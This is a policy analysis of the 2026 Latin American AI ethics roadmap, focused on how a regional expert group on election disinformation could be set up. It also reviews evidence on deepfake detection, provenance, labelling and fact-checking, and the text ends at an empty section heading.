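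Governments have long known about the risk of duplication. The 2024 texts call for coordination with eLAC and Red GEALC, but neither sets out how to do it. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) describes a second regional AI working group that year, on the design of AI policy within the digital agenda. Its mandate was to end with the ministerial conference of late 2024. Institutions from Chile and Uruguay coordinated it, and the same two countries led the AI ethics group in turn. Officials also had other invitations, including one for AGESIC to a regional dialogue on AI policy in Costa Rica that December, organised with the IDB (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025).

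Merging the AI ethics process into eLAC would mean fewer meetings. ECLAC has a permanent secretariat and a published record of follow-up, and eLAC2028 now explicitly covers AI. But ethics could become a few objectives among 36, and the roadmap would lose its direct connection to the UNESCO Recommendation. Dividing the work seems better for now. The Working Group could leave general studies of skills and computing to ECLAC, keep the products on disinformation and discrimination, and send its product list to Brazil, eLAC's chair, before commissioning anything new. If the 2027 summit is late again, the case for a merger will be much stronger.

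### Full consensus or smaller groups

Summits like the one in Santo Domingo aim for a text that every government present can accept. This gives the text broad legitimacy and gives countries with few AI specialists a claim on the same courses and guides as Brazil or Chile. But the wording is usually vague, because any government can hold out against a firm commitment. Judging by its summary, the Santo Domingo text fits this pattern.

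In Madrid, ministers instead let each country decide whether to join the alliance and contribute. They went ahead even though Argentina and Paraguay had dissociated themselves, according to Diario Libre. The advantage of this approach is that members have at least promised to do something, but the alliance is only a month old and nobody yet knows whether they will. Its governance model, which will determine what counts as a contribution, is also unproven.

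Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division of productive and business development, told reporters in São Paulo that Latin America should speak "with a single voice" in international discussions of AI, despite ideological differences. This is a good argument for consensus when governments take a common position to the UN or negotiate with large technology companies, because a larger group has more influence. It is a weaker argument for consensus on a playbook or an online course, since five countries can write one as well as twenty can.

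The right size of group depends on the product. A data standard becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, so it needs broad consultation from the start. A course needs only one competent team. The playbook can start with a few countries that expect elections soon, since they have the strongest reason to begin, and others can adapt the result. The 2024 rules already allow subgroups of interested countries, so nobody has to reopen the declaration.

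In a region this unequal, the governments with the most staff will tend to lead small groups and may write products that suit themselves. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) cites an index of AI and democratic values that gives Uruguay 10 points, the Dominican Republic 5 and Venezuela 3. The index measures policy rather than staff numbers, but it gives an idea of how much countries' starting points differ. A simple safeguard would be to require each subgroup to include at least one country with little AI regulation of its own and to test the draft there.

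On balance, governments should keep consensus for the list of products and for joint positions abroad, and let smaller groups do the rest. A government that objects to a product can then stay out of the subgroup without blocking the product.

### What civil society asked for

Civil society groups met around the summit but, as far as public accounts show, had no formal part in its decisions. Globethics ran an online meeting on 19 June and a side event in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before ministers met. The organisers had good access to officials, and the side event's programme lists the heads of OGTIC and of the Dominican government's ethics office among the opening speakers.

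The timing left little room to influence the text. The available version of the first roadmap is dated 2 October 2024, one day before the Montevideo summit opened. If officials worked to a similar schedule in 2026, they had almost finished the text when the side event began. Derechos Digitales (2025), a digital rights organisation, had already complained more broadly that debates on AI rules move fast, follow agendas and timetables that are not always clear, and generally lack adequate input from civil society or Latin American countries.

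The side event's main result was a position paper with contributions from 30 organisations and academic institutions. They wrote it for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July, and submitted it to the Dialogue's secretariat. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version. The Dominican Republic is the only Caribbean country listed for the endorsers, so the paper represents Latin American groups much better than Caribbean ones. The endorsers also include CENIA, which helped to coordinate eLAC's AI group in 2024, so civil society and the official processes sometimes overlap.

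The organisations made ten main demands. First on the list is technological sovereignty, a word that one critic found missing from the Santo Domingo Declaration. Several others have a possible counterpart in what governments agreed:

| What the organisations asked for | Closest commitment in public accounts of the Santo Domingo agreement |
|---|---|
| A binding right to take part in AI governance, with access to information and the power to request audits | None; academics can take part in the expert group |
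| Regional computing, independent audit capacity, training, and use of the readiness assessment | Studies and workshops on infrastructure; a possible course on AI skills |
| Action on AI that amplifies violence against women and children, with safety duties for developers | An online course on gender and AI |
| Water, energy and carbon use as a test of whether AI is trustworthy | A line of action on the environment, without a named product |
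| Binding international instruments and bans on uses such as social scoring | None; the declaration is itself non-binding |

The other demands include a fund for languages with little digital text, independent audits with human oversight, and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. The organisations also want connectivity, work and digital literacy at the centre of the agenda, with dedicated funding.

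There is no public evidence that governments took up the paper. The two agendas share several subjects, but most were already in the 2024 roadmap, so the overlap doesn't show influence. The paper's final version cites the Santo Domingo Declaration, so the organisations must have finished it after ministers approved the declaration. Ministers could at most have heard earlier versions of the demands, so it would be unfair to say they rejected the paper. The binding demands would probably have failed anyway, because the governments' own commitments at the summit were not binding.

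The Working Group can still act on two proposals. The organisations recommend aligning work on computing, data and talent with eLAC, partly so that it outlasts any one outside funder, and the group could start on that now. They also propose a follow-up mechanism led by civil society and academia in collaboration with governments, with public indicators and regular reports, including one for the next ministerial summit. The Working Group currently reviews its own work, so this mechanism would provide the independent check that the process lacks. It wouldn't need consensus, because universities and civil society groups can begin without permission. But they need to know what to measure, so the Dominican presidency can help most by publishing the full roadmap and its timeline.

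## Setting up the expert group on disinformation

The expert group's mandate is to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop practical tools for a coordinated response. By early December 2026, more than five months after the summit, there was no readily available record of any members being appointed, terms of reference or a meeting. If the roadmap's 12 months run from the summit, nearly half of that time had passed.

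Names may be circulating privately among the focal points. On 28–30 July, the Dominican electoral board and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, held a conference in Santo Domingo on AI and elections. CAF was among the sponsors, according to the programme (IDEA Internacional, 2026). The conference would have been a convenient occasion to present the expert group, but apparently no one did so, and there is no evident link between the two.

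The mandate is broad for a group whose members have other jobs. They could review evidence a few times a year and advise on tools, but they couldn't monitor social media every day in about 20 countries. Unless someone pays for permanent staff, the group will have to rely on organisations that already monitor it, most of which are fact-checkers.

However, *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* lists technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations as members, but not fact-checkers. The list may not be exhaustive, but leaving out fact-checkers would be a mistake. Their regional network, LatamChequea, has 47 organisations in 20 countries, according to *LatamChequea 2026*, Elósegui's (2026) report from the network's November meeting in Mexico City. At the meeting, the network asked governments, platforms and funders to support independent verification,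 according to the Mexican fact-checking outlet Verificado (2026). Giving fact-checkers seats in the expert group would be an inexpensive way for governments to respond.

Even with software, the group's members will have to use their own judgement to decide which kinds of falsehood concern them and then what is false. Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to tell true from false in what generative AI produces.

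### What counts as disinformation

Disinformation is usually defined as false content spread with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. The distinction matters morally but is hard to apply, because analysts can see a post but rarely know its author's motives. The same false video may be disinformation when a campaign publishes it and misinformation when a voter who believes it forwards it to relatives.

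If the group looked only at whether content is false, it would avoid the problem but miss many of the ways politicians mislead. Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, reviewed the statements by politicians it had checked over five election cycles and found 34% entirely true, O Popular reported. The rest contained some exaggeration, omission or falsehood. Lupa also found that campaigns were moving away from outright lies towards selective cuts, unfair comparisons and facts out of context. A definition wide enough to cover all of this would include about two-thirds of the statements Lupa checked. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, so the share among all political statements is probably lower, but a group using that definition would still be judging ordinary political argument.

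Brazil's presidential election shows where the group could draw a workable line. During the runoff on 25 October 2026, a Supreme Court judge extended voting by two hours because of public transport problems. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won, and his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, cited the extension in refusing to concede. A document then circulated online claiming that 1.8 million votes came in during the extra time. The official figure was 34,393, according to Girotto (2026), in *Relatório aponta fraude nas eleições, mas distorce dados do TSE*. The claimed number was more than 50 times the official one, and anyone could check it against public data.

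Bolsonaro's legal complaint is different because it concerns a real dispute. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) reports that Brazil's electoral prosecutors had opposed the extension and that several lawyers told the BBC it had no legal basis. An expert group that labelled the complaint disinformation would be taking sides. Capoccia also notes that Bolsonaro's own team had asked for longer voting hours because of heavy rain. A candidate who leaves this out may mislead people without saying anything false. The group could supply the missing context without calling the candidate a liar.

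The group would be safest assessing specific factual claims that could affect an election, public health or the response to a disaster. It should exclude opinion, satire and legal argument, and allege intent to deceive only when it has separate evidence, such as a network of fake accounts. It should consider claims whether or not AI produced them, since its name covers both disinformation and AI. People can invent vote counts without AI, and a group limited to synthetic content would have to ignore some of the most damaging claims.

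### Article 13 and the fear of censorship

Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's main human rights treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. It forbids prior censorship, except to limit children's access to public entertainment. A state may hold people liable for what they have already said only under a clear law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The article also forbids indirect restrictions, such as the abuse of official control over newsprint or broadcasting frequencies.

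Falsehood alone is not a listed ground for liability. In a 1985 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that the state may control what people publish because society has a right to truthful information. The court warned that such a system invites serious abuse and ends up violating the right it is meant to protect.

Unlike the Santo Domingo Declaration, the Convention is binding. Of the 15 countries the OECD lists for the Montevideo summit, all but Cuba and Curaçao have ratified it. Most governments taking part in the expert group will therefore have stronger duties to protect expression than to carry out the roadmap.

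Even if the expert group only publishes analysis, governments could use its findings to restrict speech. A minister could cite a finding to prosecute a journalist, press a platform to remove a post or withdraw state advertising from a newspaper. Two events in 2020 give reason to worry about this in the region. Nicaragua passed a cybercrime law that made spreading false news online punishable by prison. In Argentina, a public body launched NODIO, an observatory of disinformation in the media, and press organisations and opposition politicians objected that the state would be monitoring journalism. NODIO had no power to punish anyone, but its critics feared that journalists would censor themselves.

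The organisations around the roadmap recognise that measures against disinformation can threaten freedom of expression. *Democracias resilientes*, which the UN Development Programme (PNUD in Spanish) wrote with CAF after a regional meeting in Panama in December 2025, treats freedom of expression as a pillar of democracy that cannot be given up. Instead of restrictions, it proposes strengthening people's ability to judge information for themselves. The principles on information integrity from the UN (ONU in Spanish) include the full enjoyment of free expression in their definition of integrity. IDEA Internacional's *Ecosistemas democráticos bajo presión*, a report on a 2025 meeting of electoral authorities, journalists and others from ten countries, warns that efforts to contain disinformation must not become an excuse for censorship. It adds that eliminating disinformation is impossible and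 that trying to do so could require an unacceptable level of surveillance.

Supporters of the group can reply that independence and open methods would make it hard to misuse, because governments couldn't order a finding against a critic, and the critic could contest the published evidence. This is a good answer to the fear that the group itself would become partisan, but it only partly answers the fear about governments, which could use even an honest finding to justify a prosecution. The group can reduce this risk by assessing claims and not people, refusing to compile lists of accounts, and sending no removal requests to platforms or the police. Platforms would find a list of coordinated accounts useful, but withholding it seems justified in a group whose members may include governments that jail journalists. National fact-checkers can still report such accounts themselves.

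### Who appoints the members and who can overrule them

By default, each focal point will probably nominate a member. This is quick and gives every government a reason to support the group, but it would also produce about 20 members of uneven expertise, some of them officials who can't contradict their ministers.

UNESCO and CAF could choose the members instead. They know the specialists and are less exposed to pressure from any single government. But both answer to governments, and CAF also lends to them. A better method would be an open call, with a small selection panel in which neither governments nor the two organisations have a majority. Governments could still propose candidates. The panel would need to balance countries and languages, and reserve places for the Caribbean, since Brazil has so many researchers in this field that they could fill half the seats. Members should serve fixed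 terms, declare their funding and party ties, and lose their seats only for misconduct.

The Working Group will presumably supervise the experts, because it coordinates the whole roadmap. Its members represent governments, so the terms of reference should let a government request a study, for example of false claims about vaccines, but not decide the conclusion, delay publication or stop a study of its own party. Officials could have a short comment period, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors, and the experts could publish those comments next to the finding.

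Some officials will object that governments won't act on findings they had no power to shape, or that unelected experts shouldn't judge elected politicians. The first objection has some force, and the comment period partly answers it. The second is a reason to give the group a public procedure for complaints and corrections, but it doesn't justify a government veto, because politicians are too often the source of the content. In a sample from 16–26 August 2026, Lupa found at least 37 unlabelled AI-made items on the official accounts of Brazilian candidates, according to Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026). A president running for re-election would obviously want to block a report on such a finding.

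The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is a useful comparison. The European Commission began funding it in 2020 and required its governance to be independent of public authorities, including the Commission. A consortium led by the European University Institute in Florence set it up. Universities, fact-checkers and media education specialists do most of the work together in national and regional hubs. The centre combines their results, for example in monthly briefs based on the findings of fact-checkers across Europe.

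The expert group could copy this division of labour fairly cheaply. LatamChequea's members and a few universities could act as the hubs, while the experts agreed common methods and analysed the combined results. The funding would be harder to copy, because EDMO had a single public funder over several years and no comparable funding for the expert group has been made public. EDMO's dependence on the Commission also leaves it open to the charge that it serves its funder. A Latin American version could reduce this risk by accepting money from several sources, capping each one's share, and having a university or foundation hold the funds.

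### Access to platform data

Without data from the platforms, the group can count examples but can't tell how many people saw them or whether a fake spread through ordinary users or paid promotion. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but only for research on risks within the EU, so a researcher in Lima or Kingston can't use it to study an election at home.

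Researchers cannot rely on platforms to share data voluntarily. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. National rules can also have unintended results. After Brazil's electoral court required a public archive of political advertising in 2024, Google stopped accepting political ads in the country, so there was no archive to study.

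Countries may get better results by negotiating with platforms as a region. IDEA Internacional's report explains that platforms give priority to agreements with large national markets, while many electoral bodies lack the means to demand the same cooperation or data. The participants proposed a formal forum to agree minimum conditions for data access and for tracing content during elections. The expert group could write the technical request, specifying which data are needed, in what format, how quickly and with what privacy protections. Governments would have to negotiate, since specialists have nothing to offer or withhold. Brazil and Mexico would be sharing their influence with smaller countries and might reasonably ask for help with the costs in return.

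Private messages are a separate problem. WhatsApp's share in the spread of the falsehoods Lupa examined was still 46% in 2025, down from almost 90% in 2024, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the company nor researchers can simply search them. The group shouldn't ask for access, because a regional body that can read private conversations is what its critics fear most. Fact-checkers can instead collect messages that users choose to forward to them. This sample overrepresents people who are suspicious of what they receive, but collecting it doesn't require surveillance.

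For public posts, the group should receive totals and anonymised samples wherever possible, and store any personal data at a university. Governments should get the findings but not the user data behind them.

### What the group should publish

Publication is the main safeguard against misuse and the only way outsiders can judge the group's work. At a minimum, the group should publish its definition of disinformation, how it selects claims, the evidence for each finding, its corrections and its funding sources. It should also publish every government request, including those it declined, which would make it difficult for a government to ask for studies only of its opponents.

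A fixed timetable, with reports published each quarter, would also make it harder to accuse the group of timing a report to hurt a candidate, and harder for a minister to quietly postpone one. During a campaign the group may have to work faster, but it could leave urgent checks to national fact-checkers and only share their results across borders.

The most valuable early product would be a regional baseline. Participants in the 2025 meeting asked for citizen observatories with comparable measures of disinformation and gender-based violence. Fact-checkers in different countries count different things over different periods, so nobody can tell whether disinformation is a bigger problem in Peru than in Panama. The experts could agree on a short set of measures, including the number of distinct false claims, the share made with AI, the number of views where known, and the type of account that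 posted first. They could test these in three or four countries before June 2027, even without special access to platform data.

### How much AI-made content circulates

The best starting point for the region as a whole is *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), a study from International IDEA and the communication school of Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. It examines how AI affects political advertising and the creation, selection and moderation of content. The study looks in detail at the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and reviews whether global and regional AI policies address elections.

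They found isolated and limited uses of AI in 2024, including deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do what they did not. They concluded that AI had only marginally improved politicians' ability to distort information and that its influence on elections remained limited, although they expected that influence to grow. They were most concerned about degrading synthetic content aimed at women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Most of the policies they reviewed neglected electoral manipulation by AI, gender-based harm and the money people make from disinformation.

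The study is a limited baseline for the expert group. Its cases come from Brazil and Mexico, the region's two largest countries, neither of which is Caribbean, and they predate much of the recent improvement in AI-made video. A newer regional study from the freedom of expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026) covers campaigns, electoral administration and citizen participation. It also describes AI as both beneficial and harmful, with fraudulent deepfakes among the harms.

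Recent counts come mostly from Brazil, and mostly from the fact-checker Lupa. Agência Brasil reported that AI-made falsehoods in Lupa's checks rose from 39 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, or from 4.6% of all checks to 25%. The share rose partly because the total fell, as the percentages imply about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025. Had the total stayed the same, the 2025 share would have been about 19%. In 2024 most of the AI content was used for scams, such as fake celebrity advertisements, but in 2025 almost 45% of it had an ideological slant.

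Lupa and the Brazilian university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images from February to June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). The numbers grew much larger when the official campaign began in August. Lupa confirmed AI use in 282 of 314 suspicious items sampled from 16–26 August, A Crítica reported. Lula appeared in 115 and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56.

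By 28 September, Lupa's monitoring project, VigIA, had recorded 920 items of AI content. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reported that 554 of them, or 60%, were deepfakes, and Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, gave the dates. Most of the 920 items lacked the label that Brazil's electoral rules require. Ordinary users posted a large share of them, according to Último Segundo's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026), so a group that looked only for professional operations would miss much of the activity.

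The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) gives the total on the eve of the runoff as 1,423, with 54% unlabelled. This works out at about 21 items a day up to 28 September and 19 a day after that. The pace didn't rise as the vote approached, which is slight evidence that such posts weren't becoming more common. But the count may depend more on how many posts Lupa's staff could examine than on how many existed. It also covers AI-made election posts in general, not only false ones, so a labelled campaign cartoon counts the same as a fake confession.

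Two international estimates of AI deception in elections differ because they measure different things. Marcela Ríos Tobar, International IDEA's regional director, cites research from the German Marshall Fund that found significant deepfake campaigns in 39% of the elections it monitored in 30 countries from late 2023. Brazil's federal prosecution service, MPF, cites a survey by the International Panel on the Information Environment that found at least some deceptive AI-generated content, including text, in about 80% of countries with competitive elections in 2024. Both figures can be right, since most elections have some deceptive AI content and a minority have a major deepfake campaign. In *De Colombia a Brasil*, Ríos Tobar (2026) concludes that the catastrophic forecasts of two years earlier call for a less alarmist view but much more preparation. She also believes that AI-assisted disinformation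 has strengthened claims of fraud in Latin America's 2026 elections.

Comparable counts for other countries in the region are hard to find, so the expert group would begin with detailed information on Brazil, dated information on Mexico and very little on the Caribbean.

### Whether it changes minds

None of these counts measures persuasion. View counts come closer, but they only measure reach. TikTok videos in which AI-generated "voters" announced their choice for president had 7.4 million views by late August, according to Bortolon's *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (2026). Brazil has more than 150 million voters, one person can account for many views, and some viewers already supported the candidate or recognised the fake. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reported that AI was most often used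 in the campaign to fake endorsements of a candidate, which also drew millions of views. It is unclear how many votes any of this changed, if any.

The OECD's database entry on the 40 viral items blurs the same distinction by stating that the content misled voters, which a count of viral videos can't establish. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the expert group should check the original research before repeating such claims.

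Becker Castellaro and colleagues give two reasons to expect small effects from more content. Influencing voters is difficult, and manipulative content mostly appeals to people who already distrust institutions or strongly support a party, so it tends to confirm their opinions. Demand for this content limits its effect, and AI mainly increases supply. In their view, content may be the least important part of the problem, after distribution, politicians willing to build a false account of reality, and groups of people ready to accept it. They also consider it almost impossible to isolate AI's effect on an election result, because AI can slightly alter many stages in how information spreads.

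Controlled experiments can isolate an effect, though in simpler conditions. Researchers have found that a conversation with an AI chatbot can shift people's political opinions, and that AI can be at least as persuasive as people. But participants usually pay attention to the arguments, while voters scrolling through a feed may not.

A campaign might also try to persuade people covertly, for example with a chatbot that inserts political arguments into conversations about other topics. Users might not resist arguments they didn't recognise as persuasion, but they might also pay too little attention to the arguments to change their minds.

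A deepfake in a social media feed makes a brief false claim and, unlike a chatbot, doesn't respond to the viewer's objections. The expert group therefore can't use experiments with chatbots to estimate how many votes a fake endorsement wins. And a campaign that wanted to persuade people through conversation would first have to get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot.

Disinformation can do harm even when its average effects are small. A close election can be decided by less than one percentage point. A degrading fake can drive a woman out of politics without changing any votes, and a false claim of fraud can lead supporters to reject a result after everyone has voted. UNESCO official Gisselle Burbano regards disinformation as a direct threat to human rights and the quality of democratic processes.

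The evidence suggests different priorities from those implied by headlines about deepfakes. The expert group should record the reach and likely harm of disinformation as well as the number of items, and track false claims about voting whether or not AI made them. It should also study chatbots, because more than a billion people now use AI and a model that openly argues for a candidate could be more persuasive than a fake video, even if every fact it uses is true. Persuasion that uses only true facts falls outside any reasonable definition of disinformation, so the group could study it but would have no grounds to label it false.

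## Responding to a disinformation incident

The playbook is meant for urgent cases, such as when an electoral authority discovers a fake recording on the eve of a vote and may have only a few hours to respond. The expert group, by contrast, can take weeks to study a false claim. Governments did not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026, and in August the OECD still listed it as an output to be promoted.

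The drafters could start from a guide to AI and elections by Coding Rights, a Brazilian digital rights organisation. The guide includes a protocol for responding to deepfakes and a list of verification tools. Part of it covers effective progressive communication, so a government would need a politically neutral version. That version would also need to cover more than elections, because a false evacuation order can do more harm than a fake endorsement.

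### Who does what

A regional meeting that IDEA Internacional organised called for joint work by electoral and judicial institutions, parties, media, platforms, academia and civil society. All of them have a part, but an official with a crisis at midnight needs to know whom to phone. The playbook should therefore assign each step to someone. One workable division is as follows:

| Step | Who acts | What the playbook must settle |
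|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Fact-checkers, journalists and public agencies send reports to one duty officer | Which reports open an incident |
| Verifying | Fact-checkers examine the claim; a university laboratory examines the file | What evidence is enough, and how to express doubt |
| Judging severity | The duty officer of the responsible agency, with an outside fact-checker | When to respond and when only to watch |
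| Responding | The agency that knows the subject; platforms and courts within their legal powers | Who speaks, where, and in what order |
| Coordinating across borders | Focal points and the fact-checkers' regional network | What to share, in what format |
| Reviewing afterwards | The agency writes the report; the expert group compares reports | What to publish, and by when |

Which agency should respond depends on the subject. An electoral authority should handle a false voting date, and a health ministry should handle a vaccine rumour. Neither should let a politician whom the content attacks or favours decide how serious the incident is.

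Reach alone is a poor measure of an incident's severity. Two days before an election, a false voting date seen by 3,000 people in one town may need an answer within the hour, while a crude video of a president singing may need no answer even after two million views. The duty officer should ask what people would do if they believed the claim, whether it is spreading beyond the group where it started, how much time is left and whether anyone could undo the harm. These questions matter much more than whether AI was involved.

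### Four ways to check where content came from

A provenance record is attached to a file and describes how the file was made and edited. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature and compute the fingerprint again. If someone has changed the content since the record was signed, the fingerprints won't match.

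The method works well when the record survives, but it often doesn't. A screenshot has no record of the original, and many platforms delete the data on upload. When Washington Post journalists uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in 2025, only YouTube gave users any indication of its origin. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that content is real or fake, and a valid one can mislead. Nikon revoked its camera certificates in 2025 after a user got a camera to sign an image it had not captured.

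Watermarks are harder to lose because they are in the content itself. The AI generator makes tiny changes to pixels, sound or word choice, in a pattern that people can't perceive but matching software can find. Google's SynthID, the best-known example, usually survives compression and light editing. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool was involved, but its absence is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because many generators don't add one and determined users can remove it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada reported that their tool, UnMarker, removed SynthID from 79% of test images, though Google disputed the figure. Others have shown that an attacker can copy some watermarks onto real photographs.

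Trained detectors work without cooperation from the generator's maker. Developers train a model to distinguish real from synthetic examples, and it then scores new files. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. The best commercial products correctly classified about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips, and free ones did considerably worse. Accuracy may be lower in 2026, because detectors tend to fail on output from generators that were not covered in their training. Compression and background music also cause errors, as do languages with little training data, so a detector that does well on English audio may be unreliable in Haitian Creole or Guaraní.

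People who only look or listen do little better than chance at detecting deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Professional checkers do better because they also use other evidence. They search for the original footage, compare the background with maps, and ask the person shown where they were that day. These checks take hours and require skilled staff. If the recording is wholly synthetic, there may also be no original to find.

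Becker Castellaro and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no reliable method could yet detect AI content with the speed and accuracy needed to limit its worst effects. The playbook should therefore require checkers to combine methods. A watermark together with a denial from the person shown is fairly strong evidence of a fake. A detector score alone should never justify a public accusation.

Officials also need to be able to say that they don't yet know whether content is authentic. Some politicians dismiss genuine reports as fakes, and doubt about what is real can help them. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly not against video. An agency that wrongly calls a real recording AI-made would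 give such a false claim official support.

### Why most alarms can be false

Accuracy figures can mislead anyone who wants to scan a whole platform. In a hypothetical case, an agency runs a detector on 100,000 posts, of which 1% are AI fakes. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts.

| | AI fakes | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
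| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged posts, or about 15%, are fakes. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of the other posts, but there are 99 of them for every fake, so most flags are wrong. If the agency removed everything flagged, it would delete 4,950 posts that were not AI fakes. Having staff check each flagged post for ten minutes would take 975 hours.

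If a better detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the posts that aren't fakes, about 48% of its flags would be correct. But the agency can gain more by choosing what to scan. Suppose it runs the original detector only on 1,000 posts that users or fact-checkers have already reported, and half of those are fakes. The detector would flag 475 posts, of which 450, or about 95%, would be fakes. Selection also helps explain why Lupa confirmed AI use in most of the suspicious items it sampled in Brazil in August.

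Even then the detector misses one fake in ten. A second detector would catch some of these only if it made different mistakes, and products trained on similar data often make the same ones. Agencies should therefore use detectors to decide what people check first.

### AI-made and false are different things

In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, Luciana Benotti says there is no mathematical way to separate true from false AI output. None of the four methods above can establish alone whether a statement is true. A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, without comparing the result with the world. A false sentence can therefore be very likely, for example because many people have repeated it.

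Benotti is right that no general method guarantees the answer, but some mathematical methods help. Researchers at Oxford ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Large differences suggest that the answers are invented. The method detects many such answers, but it fails when the model repeats the same falsehood every time. Some claims, such as sums and mathematical proofs, can also be checked formally, but most political claims cannot. For example, refuting the invented count of late votes in Brazil required the official figure, which no analysis of the document's wording could have supplied.

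Checkers should therefore answer two questions separately: whether AI made the content, and whether the content is true. All four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Made with AI** | A clinic's correct opening hours, read by a synthetic voice | A cloned voice announcing that a candidate has withdrawn |
| **Made without AI** | A genuine photograph of a flooded polling station | A typed document with an invented vote count |

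A detector helps with the first question and a fact-check with the second. An agency that merges the two questions will treat the clinic's message as suspect and let the typed document pass because no AI was involved. Each incident record should have a separate field for each answer, with a level of confidence.

### What experiments show about responses

Fact-checking is the response with the best evidence from the region. In 2020 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with several thousand participants and 22 fact-checks. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Reading a fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59 points, and most effects were still visible more than two weeks later. However, the researchers showed participants the fact-checks, while on a real platform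 many people who see a false claim never see the correction.

Natalia Aruguete and colleagues ran another experiment during Argentina's 2019 election. Participants were more willing to share fact-checks that confirmed a true statement than ones that rated a statement false. This suggests that an agency could reach more people by leading with the correct information, such as "Polling stations close at 6 p.m.", and leaving the false closing time for the text below.

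Corrections don't always work. Frederico Batista Pereira and colleagues found that political rumours in Brazil's 2018 election were resistant to correction. Corrections also tend to have different effects during elections and epidemics than at ordinary times, because people are anxious and facts are changing.

Advance warnings can reach people before they form an opinion. John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested this approach in the United States and with almost 3,000 Brazilians after the 2022 election. Participants who read about common false claims of fraud and the safeguards that protect the vote became more confident in elections and less likely to believe claims of fraud. In a follow-up in the United States, the explanation of safeguards worked better without an opening warning that others might try to mislead the reader. Electoral authorities should therefore explain plainly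 how they count votes, well before election day, and put less effort into warning people that others might mislead them.

More general advance warnings have smaller effects. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements and found that recognition of a technique improved by around 5% among about 22,000 American users. The effect per person is small, but the videos are cheap and can reach millions.

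The effect of a label depends on its wording. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 American participants. Labels telling readers that fact-checkers had found a post false reduced belief in it by about 28% and willingness to share it by about 25%. The labels also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels that only disclosed AI use, on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. These labels made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, with about a third of the effect of a "false" label. AI labels are useful for disclosure, but they correct false claims only weakly and make true content seem slightly less accurate.

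Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when only some false headlines had warnings, readers judged the unlabelled false ones more accurate, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. If only half of AI content is labelled, readers could similarly trust the other half more.

Removing posts is the hardest response to test because researchers usually can't make a platform delete posts at random. The closest experiment in the region is by Tiago Ventura and colleagues, who paid some of about 770 Brazilian WhatsApp users to avoid photos, videos and audio in the weeks before the 2022 election. Those users saw fewer false rumours, but their ability to tell true rumours from false did not measurably change. If a few weeks of much lower exposure barely affects beliefs, removing a single post probably won't affect them much either. But removal can prevent harm that does not depend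 on belief. A sexual deepfake humiliates a candidate even if every viewer knows it is fake, and a fraudulent link can cost a single victim their savings.

Under the playbook, the first response to a false factual claim should normally be a fact-check, along with a request that platforms attach a label linking to it. Explanations published in advance are suited to claims that return at every election, such as the claim that voting machines were hacked. Removal should be reserved for content that is unlawful and does harm whether or not people believe it, and the procedure should respect the region's binding rules on free expression.

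### When a denial spreads the rumour

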